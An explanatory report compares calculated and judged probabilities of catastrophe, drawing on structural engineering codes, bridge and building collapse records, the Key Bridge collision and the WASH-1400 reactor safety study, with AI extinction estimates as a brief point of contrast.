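# Judged and calculated probabilities of catastrophe: how reliable are expert risk estimates?

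## Calculated and judged probabilities

A probability of catastrophe is a number for how likely a disaster is, usually within a stated period. The disaster might be the collapse of a bridge within a year or the extinction of humanity within a century. Such numbers are either calculated or judged. A calculated probability comes from a model of how the event would happen, with inputs from measurements, tests or records where these exist. A judged probability, also called a credence, is a number for how strongly a person expects the event, given everything they know.

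Calculated and judged probabilities reach the public in the same form. A bridge designer may give a collapse risk of one in a million a year, the strictest target proposed in *Target Reliability* by the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an engineering body that drafts model design rules. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, and a public dispute followed, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported. Ten percent over a decade is roughly 1% a year, about 10,000 times the bridge figure. The two are not directly comparable, because the designer's figure applies to one structure as drawn and leaves out human error, while Hubinger's is a personal opinion about an event without precedent.

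### Frequency and credence

Philosophers do not agree on a single meaning of "probability". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) lists five, and two of them matter here.

On the frequency view, the probability of an event is the share of cases in which it happens within a reference class, meaning a set of similar cases. A fair die has a one-in-six probability of landing on two because, in a long run of throws, about a sixth of them land on two, which anyone can check by counting. The same definition applies in theory to structures. If *N* similar bridges stand for *T* years and each fails at a rate of *p* per year, an observer should see about *p* × *T* × *N* failures. With 10,000 bridges, 50 years and a rate of one in a million, the expected number of failures is 0.5.

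By contrast, nobody can replay a football match a thousand times to see how often the home side wins. A supporter who gives the home side a 60% chance is reporting a credence. That figure is not arbitrary, since the supporter knows the injuries and recent results, but another well-informed supporter may say 45% without making any mistake in arithmetic.

Evidence can bring a credence close to a frequency. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, combines an opinion held before seeing the data (the prior) with the data to give a revised opinion (the posterior). Someone with no firm view about a die who watches 6,000 throws, 1,000 of them twos, will end up putting the probability of a two very close to one in six, whatever their initial guess. The distinction between frequency and credence therefore matters much less in practice when data are plentiful, but data on catastrophes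 are scarce.

### Chance and ignorance

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, also uses the die to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. If the die is well balanced, the player knows the probability of each face but not the result of the next throw. This uncertainty is called aleatoric (or aleatory) and comes from chance variation. If the die may be loaded, the player doesn't know the probabilities either. This adds epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge.

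Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatoric if not. The classification therefore depends partly on the modeller. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, stress that the two often occur together in engineering. Wind on a building varies by chance, but engineers know its long-run pattern only from a limited record, so their description of that variation is also uncertain. Li and colleagues compare this to looking at a random reality through imperfect glasses.

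A probability alone may not show what kind of uncertainty lies behind it. For example, the right credence in heads is 50% both for an ordinary coin and for a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, with no clue as to which. One toss of the trick coin reveals how every later toss will land, but the probability of heads on the ordinary coin is still 50% after a thousand tosses.

Axios observed that inside an AI laboratory, a 10% estimate of catastrophe can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. One researcher might mean that the outcome depends on luck, with a bad outcome one time in ten. Another might be 90% confident that the danger is negligible and 10% confident that disaster is nearly certain. Research could move the second researcher's estimate towards zero or one, but it would change the first researcher's much less.

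### How each kind of number comes about

*How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) describes how analysts calculate the probabilities of accidents in complex technical systems. They first define the bad outcomes, such as the loss of a crew, and list the disturbances that could start an accident leading to each one. They draw logic diagrams that trace how a disturbance, followed by further failures, leads to the outcome, and they attach a probability to each sequence. Finally, they rank the sequences by expected frequency, and independent experts review the work.

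The probability that two events both happen equals the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other *given that the first has happened*. Suppose a cooling pump fails on one demand in a hundred, and so does its backup. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail on one demand in 10,000. But suppose a flood that stops the main pump often stops the backup too, so that the backup fails one time in ten when the main pump has failed. Both then fail on one demand in 1,000, even though each pump's own failure rate is still one in a hundred.

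The inputs to a calculated probability vary in quality. Paté-Cornell lists records from the system itself, records from similar equipment elsewhere, laboratory tests, engineering models and expert opinion. When engineers designed the first nuclear power plants, for instance, their best source of experience was the reactors in US Navy submarines. The calculation produces a probability, ideally with a range around it. Analysts can compare this with the failures that occur and, where failures are rare, with near misses and the behaviour of individual parts.

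A judged probability has the same stages, but most of them take place in someone's head. The input is whatever the expert has read, built or seen. The model is the expert's sense of how these things fit together, seldom written down in full. Paté-Cornell notes that expert opinions often reflect feelings, fears and wishes as well as knowledge. The output is a number, often without a range. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes p(doom), the usual shorthand for the probability a person assigns to an AI catastrophe, as a "best guess".

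Judged extinction risks are hard to check. Philip Tetlock, who studies the accuracy of expert forecasts, tested such forecasts by tying each one to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) points out that waiting is not a satisfactory method when the forecast event is everyone's death. He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called an estimate of 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

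Engineers' failure probabilities, like AI researchers' risk estimates, depend partly on judgement. JCSS's *Bayesian Interpretation of Probabilities* rejects the frequency interpretation for structural design altogether, because it requires unchanging conditions and a very large body of evidence, and data on structures are almost always too scarce or too generic. The committee tells engineers to treat their failure probabilities as degrees of belief, informed by data where there are any and by the judgement of a group of experts where there are not. *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues, 2025) reports that the profession still debates how to interpret these probabilities after more than 50 years of using them.

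Judgement matters most when engineers choose the mathematical curve that describes a load, because they need the curve to hold far out in the tail, where they have few measurements or none. Suppose a load averages 100 units with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20, and the structure fails at 195. If the load follows a bell curve, the probability that it exceeds 195 is about one in a million. If it follows a lognormal curve, which has a longer upper tail, the same average and spread give about one in 4,000. A few dozen measurements will often fit either curve. The JCSS concedes that results can be very sensitive to the type of curve, and that settling which type is right would take an unrealistic amount of data. It therefore standardises the choice, which makes calculations comparable but does not make them accurate.

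The statistician David Spiegelhalter goes further in *Why probability probably doesn't exist* (2025) and argues that any numerical probability rests on judgements and often doubtful assumptions. That seems right, but some probabilities are still better supported than others, and Spiegelhalter does not suggest otherwise. Someone who has inspected a coin and watches it bounce off a hard floor has better reason to say 50% than someone who watches a shady stranger flip a coin so that it turns only a few times. Estimates of catastrophe also vary in how well they are supported. From here on, this report calls an estimate grounded if its inputs come from measurement or its method has a track record on comparable events. A judged probability can therefore be grounded, if the judge has a good score on similar questions, and a calculated one can be ungrounded, if someone made up the inputs.

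### Calibration and three ways to be wrong

A single outcome cannot show that a probability was right or wrong unless the probability was zero or one. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, it may have been the one case in ten. An observer can, however, score a set of forecasts for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often such events occur. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 10%, about a tenth happen. The JCSS makes a similar claim for structural calculations. It says that careful figures will be correct on average over many decisions, provided that the intuitive part is not systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic, but it does not promise that each figure will match an observed failure rate.

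That proviso concerns bias, meaning estimates that are too high or too low on average. In the load example, an engineer who takes the average to be 100 when it is really 110 will use the bell curve and report a probability of one in a million, when the true figure is about one in 94,000. If a whole profession errs in the same direction, consulting more of its members does not remove the bias.

Giving ranges that are too narrow is a separate fault, usually called overconfidence. An expert asked for a range that is 90% likely to contain the true value may give one that contains it only half the time, even if the middle of the range is on average exactly right. This may do little harm for everyday quantities, but it can do a great deal for rare disasters, because their probability depends on the tail of the distribution. If the average load is correctly estimated at 100 but the true standard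 deviation is 30 instead of the estimated 20, the chance of exceeding 195 is about one in 1,300, not one in a million.

Experts can also disagree widely. If two people with the same evidence put a risk at 1% and at 30%, their estimates cannot both be reliable. The combined estimate depends on the method used. The ordinary average is 15.5%, while the geometric average, which is midway between the two in ratio terms, is about 5.5%. Paté-Cornell describes weighting experts by credibility, or choosing one of them, but thinks it sometimes works better to bring them together to compare their sources and reasoning. Averaging reduces errors that run in different directions, but it does not remove a bias the experts share. Close agreement does not prove accuracy either, since experts may have learned from the same books or from each other.

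### Why small probabilities are hard to test

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can reveal bias and overconfidence. This is rarely possible when the probabilities are very small, and a long period without a catastrophe is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose an event has the same unknown probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, and has not happened yet. The chance of so clean a record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the largest *p* that remains reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5%:

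(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound, because any larger probability would have produced an unbroken record less than 5% of the time.

A bridge that has stood for 1,000 years is thus evidence only that its yearly risk of collapse, if constant, is below about three in 1,000. After 5,000 years without a collapse the bound is six in 10,000, still 600 times the designer's one in a million. Reaching a bound of one in a million would take three million years without a collapse. Engineers can pool structures, since 30,000 bridges over a century also make three million bridge-years, but then they must assume that the bridges are alike and that traffic, materials and weather have stayed the same. A collapse is far more informative than a year without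 one. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of a collapse in the first 1,000 bridge-years would be one in a thousand, so a single early collapse is strong evidence against that figure. According to Apostolakis, experienced risk analysts grow more suspicious the lower the reported probability, perhaps for this reason.

An AI researcher's estimate of one in ten is much larger, but it is still hard to test because there is only one case, not a thousand comparable ones. If a decade passes without catastrophe, a forecaster who said 1% had given that outcome a 99% chance, and a forecaster who said 10% had given it 90%. That result favours the lower estimate by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Extinction would favour the higher estimate by ten to one, but nobody would be alive to compare the forecasts.

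Support for such estimates therefore has to come from measured parts of the problem, or from how well similar methods and similar people have done on questions that were eventually answered, rather than from the final outcome. Engineers, physicists and forecasters have made a fair number of estimates that could later be checked. These help show what makes an estimate well supported, and whether expert judgements of the risk of disaster tend to be too high or too low. It is harder to say what anyone may conclude, and do, when an estimate lacks this support.

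## Bridges and buildings: calculating the chance of collapse

Structural engineers can check their risk calculations against experience better than most people who estimate rare disasters, because some of the world's roughly two billion buildings and five million bridges collapse every year. The basic calculation is short. Most of the difficulty lies in its inputs and in the causes of collapse that engineers leave out of it.

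### From strength and load to a probability

A beam breaks when the load on it exceeds its strength. Engineers write the strength as *R* (for resistance) and the effect of the load as *S*, in the same units, and define the margin between them:

*g* = *R* − *S*

The beam holds while *g* is positive and fails when *g* is negative. The boundary, *g* = 0, is called a limit state. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, describes it as the line between a desired and an undesired condition, so a structure can pass a limit state without collapsing, as when a floor sags too far. A real structure has many limit states, since a column can crush or buckle and a foundation can slip.

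Engineers know neither *R* nor *S* exactly, so they describe each with a probability distribution. Laboratories bend, shear and pull apart test pieces to measure strength, and researchers adjust their formulas to fit the results. Engineers estimate loads from records of wind, snow, floods and traffic. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) collected the resulting models in *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024). The Eurocodes are Europe's common standards for structural design.

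*Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) adapts its inputs from that work. In its tables, the standard deviation is 5% of the average for the strength of steel, 20% for the strength of timber, and 14% for the strongest wind in 50 years. It also includes a separate allowance of 26% for errors in the model that turns wind into a load on a building, so the engineers' uncertainty about the model is larger than the variation in the extreme wind.

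Short records add to the problem. Proske (2023), in *Development of Safety in Structural Standards*, reports that after floods on the Elbe in 2002, 2006, 2011 and 2013, engineers proposed raising the design flood from 4,000 to 4,545 cubic metres a second. This raised the calculated risk for structures designed to the old figure, although the structures themselves had not changed.

If *R* and *S* are independent and both follow bell curves, the margin *g* follows a bell curve too. Its average is the difference between the two averages, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation, σ) is the sum of the two variances. Dividing the average margin by its standard deviation gives the reliability index, β:

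β = (mean *R* − mean *S*) / √(σ<sub>R</sub>² + σ<sub>S</sub>²)

The index is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and failure. The failure probability follows from it:

*P*<sub>f</sub> = Φ(−β)

Here Φ(−β) is the share of a bell curve that lies more than β standard deviations below its average.

Suppose a beam's strength averages 60 units with a standard deviation of 6, and the largest load in its lifetime averages 30 with a standard deviation of 5. The margin averages 30 with a standard deviation of √(36 + 25), or 7.81, so β is about 3.84 and the failure probability is about 6 in 100,000. If the standard deviation of the strength were 9 instead of 6, β would fall to 2.91 and the failure probability would rise to about 1.8 in 1,000, roughly thirty times as high. The average strength would still be twice the average load, so an engineer who looked only at that ratio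 would call the two beams equally safe.

Telling a deviation of 6 from one of 9 takes a lot of testing. If ten specimens show a deviation of 6, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 4 to 11. Over that range, the failure probability rises from about two in a million to six in 1,000. The choice of curve matters less here than in the earlier load example. Lognormal curves would roughly double the first beam's failure probability and halve the second's.

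Real structures have many uncertain quantities, and few of them follow bell curves. Engineers can use a computer to draw random values for all of them repeatedly and count how often the structure fails. If the chance of failure is 6 in 100,000, it takes more than 1.6 million runs to produce a hundred failures. Vrouwenvelder describes a faster method, which puts every quantity on a common scale and searches, among the combinations that make the structure fail, for the one closest to the average. The distance from the average to that point is β. He warns that the search can stop at a failure point that is not the closest, and that the engineer may not notice. β is then too high and the calculated risk too low.

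### Targets and safety factors

Few engineers calculate a failure probability for an ordinary building. They follow a design code, which has a target probability built into its simple rules. For ordinary structures, the Eurocode target is a β of 3.8 over 50 years, a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. The one-year target is a β of 4.7, or about 1.3 in a million. The two roughly agree, because 1.3 in a million per year adds up to 6.5 in 100,000 over 50 years if the years are independent. They are not fully independent, because a weak column stays weak even though the weather changes from year to year.

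The 50-year target rises to 4.3 (a failure probability of about 1 in 120,000) where a failure would have severe consequences and drops to 3.3 (about 1 in 2,000) where they would be slight. Vrouwenvelder explains that, in theory, code writers should choose the level that minimises construction cost plus the cost of failure multiplied by its probability, with limits to protect human life. The target would then be stricter where extra strength is cheap. The Eurocode makes no such adjustment, and he says code writers have not settled the matter. The targets are therefore policy choices rather than figures obtained by counting collapses.

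Designers use safety factors to meet the target in daily work. In the first beam above, the most likely combination at failure is a strength of 42.3 and a load of 42.3, with the strength well below its average and the load well above. Designers start from a cautious value for the strength, one that 95% of specimens exceed, which here is 50.2. They divide it by about 1.19 to get 42.3, and can multiply the average load of 30 by 1.41 to get the same figure. A designer who checks that the reduced strength is at least as large as the increased load achieves a β of 3.84 without having to know the most likely failure point or calculate a probability.

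The Eurocode's own factors are rounder. Designers multiply permanent loads by 1.35 and variable ones, such as wind, snow and people, by 1.5. They divide the strength of concrete by 1.5 and that of reinforcing bars by 1.15. Because the same few factors apply to many kinds of structure, some designs end up much safer than others. Köhler and colleagues calculated β for 810 combinations of material, type of failure and load. With the most cautious of three permitted ways of combining the loads, β averaged 3.74, close to the target, but individual designs ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. Designs that comply with the same code can therefore have 50-year failure probabilities anywhere from about 8 in 1,000 to 3 in a million.

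Köhler and colleagues say that separate factors for wind, snow and floor loads would roughly halve the spread in β. They caution that all their absolute figures depend on the distributions they assumed. A target of one in a million a year therefore describes what a code aims for and, at best, what it achieves on average, so it is poor evidence about any particular bridge.

### Why the result is nominal

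Engineers call the calculated figure a nominal failure probability, because it covers only the causes of failure they put into the model. The main omission is gross human error, such as a misread drawing, missing reinforcement or a load the designer forgot. *Influence of human error on structural reliability* reports that failure surveys usually find that loads and materials were within the expected range in the clear majority of cases, and that the most common causes were mistakes in design and construction.

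Suppose that one in 1,000 of the beams in the earlier example contains a mistake that halves its average strength, to 30. Its average strength then equals its average load, so it has an even chance of failing. Such mistakes add 5 failures per 10,000 beams to the nominal 0.6, which makes the true rate about nine times the nominal one, even though every number in the original calculation was correct. Catching half the mistakes would nearly halve the risk, while making the sound beams stronger would hardly reduce it. When the European codes were coming into use, Thorburn and MacArthur similarly argued that too much attention to safety factors disguised the real danger, which was gross error.

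Vrouwenvelder reports that analysts are developing methods to estimate the probability of human error, but are still far from linking them meaningfully to structural calculations. Engineers deal with mistakes separately, through checking and quality control. The few estimates of the risk from such mistakes differ widely. Three studies of human error in buildings, listed in Proske and Schmid's *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings* (2022), gave failure probabilities from about 6 in a million to almost 9 in 100.

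Proske (2023) doubts that human error is still the main cause of collapse everywhere. He writes that in industrialised countries, poor design and poor quality control now play a minor role, and most collapses follow natural hazards, mainly floods for bridges and earthquakes for buildings. Part of the disagreement probably comes from classification. If a flood washes the riverbed from under a bridge pier, one investigator may attribute the collapse to the flood and another to the designer who underestimated it. In either case, a calculation that considers only traffic and the bridge's own weight may omit the cause.

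Codes also require robustness, which means that local damage, whatever its cause, should not bring down the whole structure. This defence does not depend on the calculated probability being right, so it also protects against dangers that the calculation left out or underestimated. Vrouwenvelder thinks that truly unknown dangers are very rare in structural engineering, and that forgotten or underestimated ones matter more.

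### Comparing calculations with collapses

Many engineers hold that nominal probabilities of collapse should not be compared with observed collapse rates. Spyridis and Proske (2021), in *Revised Comparison of Tunnel Collapse Frequencies and Tunnel Failure Probabilities*, list several of them and explain that the nominal probabilities could be too high because of cautious assumptions, or too low because of hidden defects and gross errors.

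Dirk Proske, an engineer at Bern University of Applied Sciences, has made the comparison anyway for one type of structure after another. He gathers published failure calculations, takes the median (the middle value) and sets it beside the median of published collapse rates. His 2023 paper gives these results:

| Structure | Calculated, per 100,000 a year | Observed, per 100,000 a year | Calculated ÷ observed |
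|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 20 | 11.7 | 1.7 |
| Dams | 34.6 | 30.2 | 1.1 |
| Tunnels | 53 | 21.5 | 2.5 |
| Retaining walls | 135 | 81.4 | 1.7 |
| Buildings | 1.06 | 0.33 | 3.2 |
| Stadiums | 28 | 3.3 | 8.5 |
| Wind turbines | 12.3 | 9.4 | 1.3 |

The stadium ratio here is calculated from Proske's own medians, although he prints it as 2.5. Overall, he puts the ratio at about 2, so structures collapse about half as often as calculated. Nuclear reactors are the only exception in his list, with a ratio slightly below 1. He attributes the gap to "implicit safety", his term for the protection that quality control and cautious assumptions provide but the calculated figure does not include.

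This contradicts an older view, still found in teaching material, that real structures fail at least ten times as often as calculated. On that view, the calculated probabilities for buildings and bridges are between one in a million and one in 100 million, while between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 American bridges fail each year. The usual explanation for the gap is human error.

Much of the conflict arises because the two sides use different calculated figures. The observed collapse rate for bridges in Proske's table is about 90 times the Eurocode's one-year target of 1.3 in a million, but only about half the median of the calculations he collected. The target applies to new structures under the loads in the code, whereas the collapse records also cover old bridges and include every cause. In an earlier paper, *Comparison of the collapse frequency and the probability of failure of bridges*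 (2019), Proske found that accidental loads such as floods were the main cause of bridge collapses, and that the observed rates met the targets for traffic and the bridge's own weight. The design target therefore greatly understates the overall chance that a bridge will collapse.

Proske's ratios also have weaknesses, and the building study shows most of them. Proske and Schmid used 21 publications, with failure probabilities that ranged from 10<sup>−19</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> a year. The lowest figure, one failure in ten billion billion years, may correctly answer a narrow question about one foundation or one column, but it cannot be the chance that a building fails, because an undetected design mistake is vastly more likely. The chance that the calculation is wrong or leaves out a way to fail is called model uncertainty, and it sets a lower limit on any believable figure.

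With a spread this wide, the median is also a doubtful summary, because the number of collapses to expect in a group of buildings depends on the average of their failure probabilities. If nine buildings each have a risk of one in a million and the tenth has a risk of one in 100, the median is one in a million but the average is about one in 1,000. Agreement between two medians therefore does not show that the calculations are calibrated in the sense used for forecasts. Testing that would require following the buildings in the calculations and counting how many fell.

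The calculated and observed figures also count different things. A calculated failure usually means that one part of the structure has passed one limit state, and the structure may well remain standing, whereas a recorded collapse means that it came down. This difference raises the calculated figure relative to the observed one, but most calculations also omit human error, which lowers it. Spyridis and Proske remark that such influences had almost cancelled out in earlier comparisons. A ratio near 2 can therefore result from two large errors in opposite directions.

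The building figures in the table leave out earthquakes and floods. Including such hazards raises the calculated median to about 6 in 10,000. Proske and Schmid estimate that earthquakes and floods multiply the observed rate by between 3 and 20, to roughly 1 to 7 in 100,000. They print an upper figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake. The calculated median is then about 9 to 60 times the observed rate, so the gap depends heavily on which hazards are counted. Proske and Schmid concede that the publications they used do not cover a representative sample of buildings.

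The observed rates are also uncertain. Spyridis and Proske collected 321 tunnel collapses, but owners and contractors rarely report failures to the public, and nobody knows exactly how many tunnels exist. They estimated that there are about 125,000 but used 50,000 to calculate the collapse rate. This makes the observed rate 2.5 times as high, a difference as large as the gap between calculation and observation in the table. Unreported collapses, in contrast, make the observed rate too low.

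On this evidence, published calculations for broad classes of structure are usually within a factor of ten of the observed collapse rate, and more often too high than too low. This is a good record compared with what is possible for events that have never happened. But the record is for large groups, in which errors about individual structures can offset each other. This accuracy also depends on a long history of correction. Proske (2023) cites research on metal bridges that found lack of knowledge accounted for more than half of the collapses before 1900 and almost none today.

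### The Key Bridge: a calculation nobody had run

Early on 26 March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost power while leaving Baltimore and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The main spans fell into the river, and six road workers died. In *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the first loss of power to a loose wire. Bridge engineers could not have predicted the loose wire, but a standard method for calculating the risk of a ship bringing down a bridge had existed since 1991.

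The method came out of an earlier disaster. In 1980 a cargo ship brought down part of the Sunshine Skyway Bridge in Florida, and the NTSB asked for design standards against such collisions. The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) published them eleven years later. The NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025) sets out the calculation, which gives the expected number of collapses a year:

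annual frequency of collapse = *N* × *PA* × *PG* × *PC* × *PF*

*N* is the number of ships of a given type, size and loading that pass each year. *PA* is the probability that a ship goes off course, and *PG* is the probability that an off-course ship hits the pier. *PC* is the probability that the bridge collapses if hit, and *PF* adjusts for anything that shields the pier. The analyst multiplies these five numbers for each class of ship and each exposed pier, then adds up the results. Because *PA* covers ships that go off course for any reason, the analyst does not have to foresee specific causes such as a loose wire, a storm or a pilot's mistake. *PA* therefore includes human error, which most structural calculations omit.

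AASHTO's limit for the most important bridges is 0.0001, or one collapse in 10,000 years. Federal rules require the calculation for new bridges on the national highway system. For bridges designed before 1991, AASHTO only recommended it, and the Maryland Transportation Authority, which owned the Key Bridge, had never done it. When the NTSB did the calculation after the collapse, using recent ship traffic, the result was 0.0029, almost 30 times the limit, or about one collapse in 340 years. The two piers beside the shipping channel accounted for 98% of the total.

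The bridge's long survival was little indication of the risk. With 3,775 large ships passing in 2023, the NTSB's figure amounts to about one collapse in 1.3 million passages. Even if the risk had been that high since the bridge opened in 1977, it would have had an 87% chance of lasting the 47 years without such a collapse. A container ship hit the same pier in 1980, but it weighed about a tenth as much as the *Dali*, and the pier's timber and concrete fender stopped it. The owner rebuilt the fender to the original specification.

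The largest container ships were about 210 metres long in 1977, while the *Dali* was 300 metres long. Members of Baltimore's harbour safety committee began discussing the growth in ship size in 2006, without result. Inspectors found the bridge in satisfactory condition in 2021 and 2023, but they were looking for deterioration, and the pier had not weakened. The *Dali* hit the pier with more than four times the force it could withstand.

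One collapse does not prove that 0.0029 was correct. The NTSB also made its calculation knowing that the bridge had collapsed, although AASHTO had set the formula long before. The owner, however, did not need a precise figure to make a decision. Even if the NTSB's result was ten times too high, the bridge's risk was still above the limit, and the results for each pier showed where to add protection.

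A grounded estimate also depends on someone gathering the data. According to ENR's *NTSB Calls Key Bridge Collapse Preventable*, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that Maryland officials had failed or been unable to supply key data on ship traffic, the channel and the strength of the piers. Her agency had to ask the federal government for help.

The NTSB identified 68 other American bridges of similar age whose owners had not assessed them against recent ship traffic, and urged the owners to run the calculation. By November 2025, 13 owners had finished. Eight reported results below the limit, and five had at least one bridge above it. Maryland's consultant found that both spans of the Chesapeake Bay Bridge exceeded the limit.

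## Nuclear reactors: calculations with judgement inside them

Bridge engineers can check their calculations against a long record of collapses, but nuclear engineers in the early 1970s had no similar record. About 50 large commercial reactors were running in the United States, and the fuel had not melted in any of them.

Until then, the risk of a major reactor accident had been a matter of opinion. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, needed a figure for an accident in which a reactor lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the AEC relied on a poll of experts, who put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The AEC conceded that "no one knows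 now or will ever know" the exact figure.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the AEC's work as regulator in 1975. Its short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), explains that AEC officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, but lacked the data and methods to prove it. By 1971, NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed suitable methods, and the AEC commissioned a calculation in 1972. AEC commissioner James Ramey said in 1973 that he would oppose publishing the result if it showed a single death, according to *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous review of a book by the NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock.

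Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known by its report number, WASH-1400. Sixty people worked on it for three years. The study's method, now called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), calculates the probability of an accident from the probabilities of the failures that lead to it.

### From a broken pipe to a melted core

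Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, which will melt without cooling. Rasmussen's team looked for every way this could happen. Some accidents, known as loss-of-coolant accidents, start with a break in the cooling system. Others start with a disturbance that forces the reactor to shut down, such as a power cut, and become dangerous if the systems that remove the decay heat then fail.

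The team drew an event tree for each of these initiating events, with a branch wherever a safeguard may work or fail. After a pipe break, the tree branches for electric power, emergency cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the plant, and the containment building. Four safeguards give 16 paths, but some of these can be ruled out. Without electric power the emergency pumps cannot run, so the tree needs no branch for whether they work. The trees for one type of reactor covered about 130,000 possible sequences, most of which the team could eliminate using its knowledge of the plant's design.

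Each branch needs a probability, and few complete safety systems had failed often enough to supply one. The team therefore drew a fault tree for each system, starting with the system's failure and working backwards to its causes. The analyst adds the probabilities of two rare faults if either is enough to disable the system, and multiplies them if it takes both, allowing for any link between the faults. The tree ends at failures of pumps, valves and switches and at human mistakes, for which some data exist.

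One sequence in the study shows how the numbers combine. A reactor lost its outside power supply about 0.2 times a year. The backup system that feeds water to the steam generators then failed 1.5 times in 10,000. In one case in five, nobody restored outside power within about an hour, in time to save the core. The frequency of a core melt by this route is therefore

0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006

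or six in a million reactor-years. The middle number is the important one. With outside power available, the same backup system failed only 0.4 times in 10,000. Some of its pumps ran on electricity, and without outside power they depended on diesel generators, one of which the plant's two reactors shared. An analyst who used the ordinary failure rate would have made the risk almost four times too low.

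The team repeated this for every important sequence. These are its main results for a pressurised water reactor, the commoner of the two American types:

| Initiating event | Frequency per million reactor-years | Resulting core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Large break in the cooling system (over 6 inches) | 100 | 3 |
| Medium break (2 to 6 inches) | 300 | 6 |
| Small break (½ to 2 inches) | 1,000 | 20 |
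| Failure of two valves between high- and low-pressure pipes | 4 | 4 |
| Loss of outside power | 200,000 | 6 |

Adding the remaining sequences and statistically combining the uncertainties brought the total to about 60 core melts per million reactor-years. For the other type, the boiling water reactor, the total was about 30. The average gave the study's best-known result, one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. The team put the upper bound at 3 in 10,000, six times that rate.

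This was about 50 times the one in a million people in the industry had often quoted. Apostolakis recalls that nuclear safety experts had expected a far lower number, but had also assumed that any core melt would be a catastrophe. The study concluded that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant, because the containment building would hold back much of the radioactivity or the molten fuel would sink into the ground.

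### One cause, several failures

Reactors have duplicate safety equipment, so the calculated risk depends heavily on how often duplicates fail together. In a common-cause failure, a single event disables several safeguards that an analyst might have counted as independent.

Suppose a plant has two backup generators, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in 10,000 attempts, like the cooling pumps described earlier. Now suppose that 5% of each generator's failures come from something that stops both, such as contaminated fuel or a flooded basement. Shared causes then stop both generators 0.05 × 0.01 of the time, or 5 times in 10,000. Coinciding separate faults add (0.95 × 0.01)², or about 0.9 in 10,000. The total is about 5.9 in 10,000, roughly six times the figure for independent generators, even though each generator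 still fails only once in 100 attempts.

Buying a third generator hardly helps. If the three failed independently, all of them would fail once in a million attempts. If the shared causes stop all three, all of them would still fail about 5 times in 10,000, which is 500 times as often. Moving one generator to higher ground, or running it on a different fuel, would help more.

The 5% is hard to estimate because joint failures are rare. For earthquakes, Rasmussen's team had almost no evidence. It estimated that an earthquake of the size a plant was designed for would disable a given safety system once in 1,000 times. Two such systems would then fail together once in a million times if they were independent and once in 1,000 if they always failed together. The team chose 3 in 100,000, the midpoint in ratio terms, and allowed for an error of a factor of 30 either way. It checked how much this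 guess mattered by assuming that the systems always failed together. That raised the total risk from earthquakes about fivefold for a plant on firm ground, to roughly 3 in 10 million a year, which was still tiny compared with the risk from other causes of a core melt.

The study's team had judged large electrical fires unlikely to matter. In March 1975, between the draft and final versions, an electrician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to foam packing around the cables. Damage to the cables disabled equipment throughout the plant. The team calculated the risk from such fires only because this one had happened. It estimated that they would cause a core melt about once in 100,000 reactor-years, equal to 20% of the risk from everything else, and concluded that its original judgement still stood because 20% was well within the study's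 margin of error.

### Where the numbers came from

The records for individual parts were patchy, but this stage of the calculation was reasonably well grounded. Rasmussen's team drew on 77 sources, including chemical plants and military equipment, and found that failure rates for the same kind of part were typically uncertain by a factor of between 3 and 10, sometimes more. The team therefore gave each rate a range instead of a single value. Two complete safety systems had enough operating experience to check the results, and their predicted failure rates were within about a factor of two of the observed ones.

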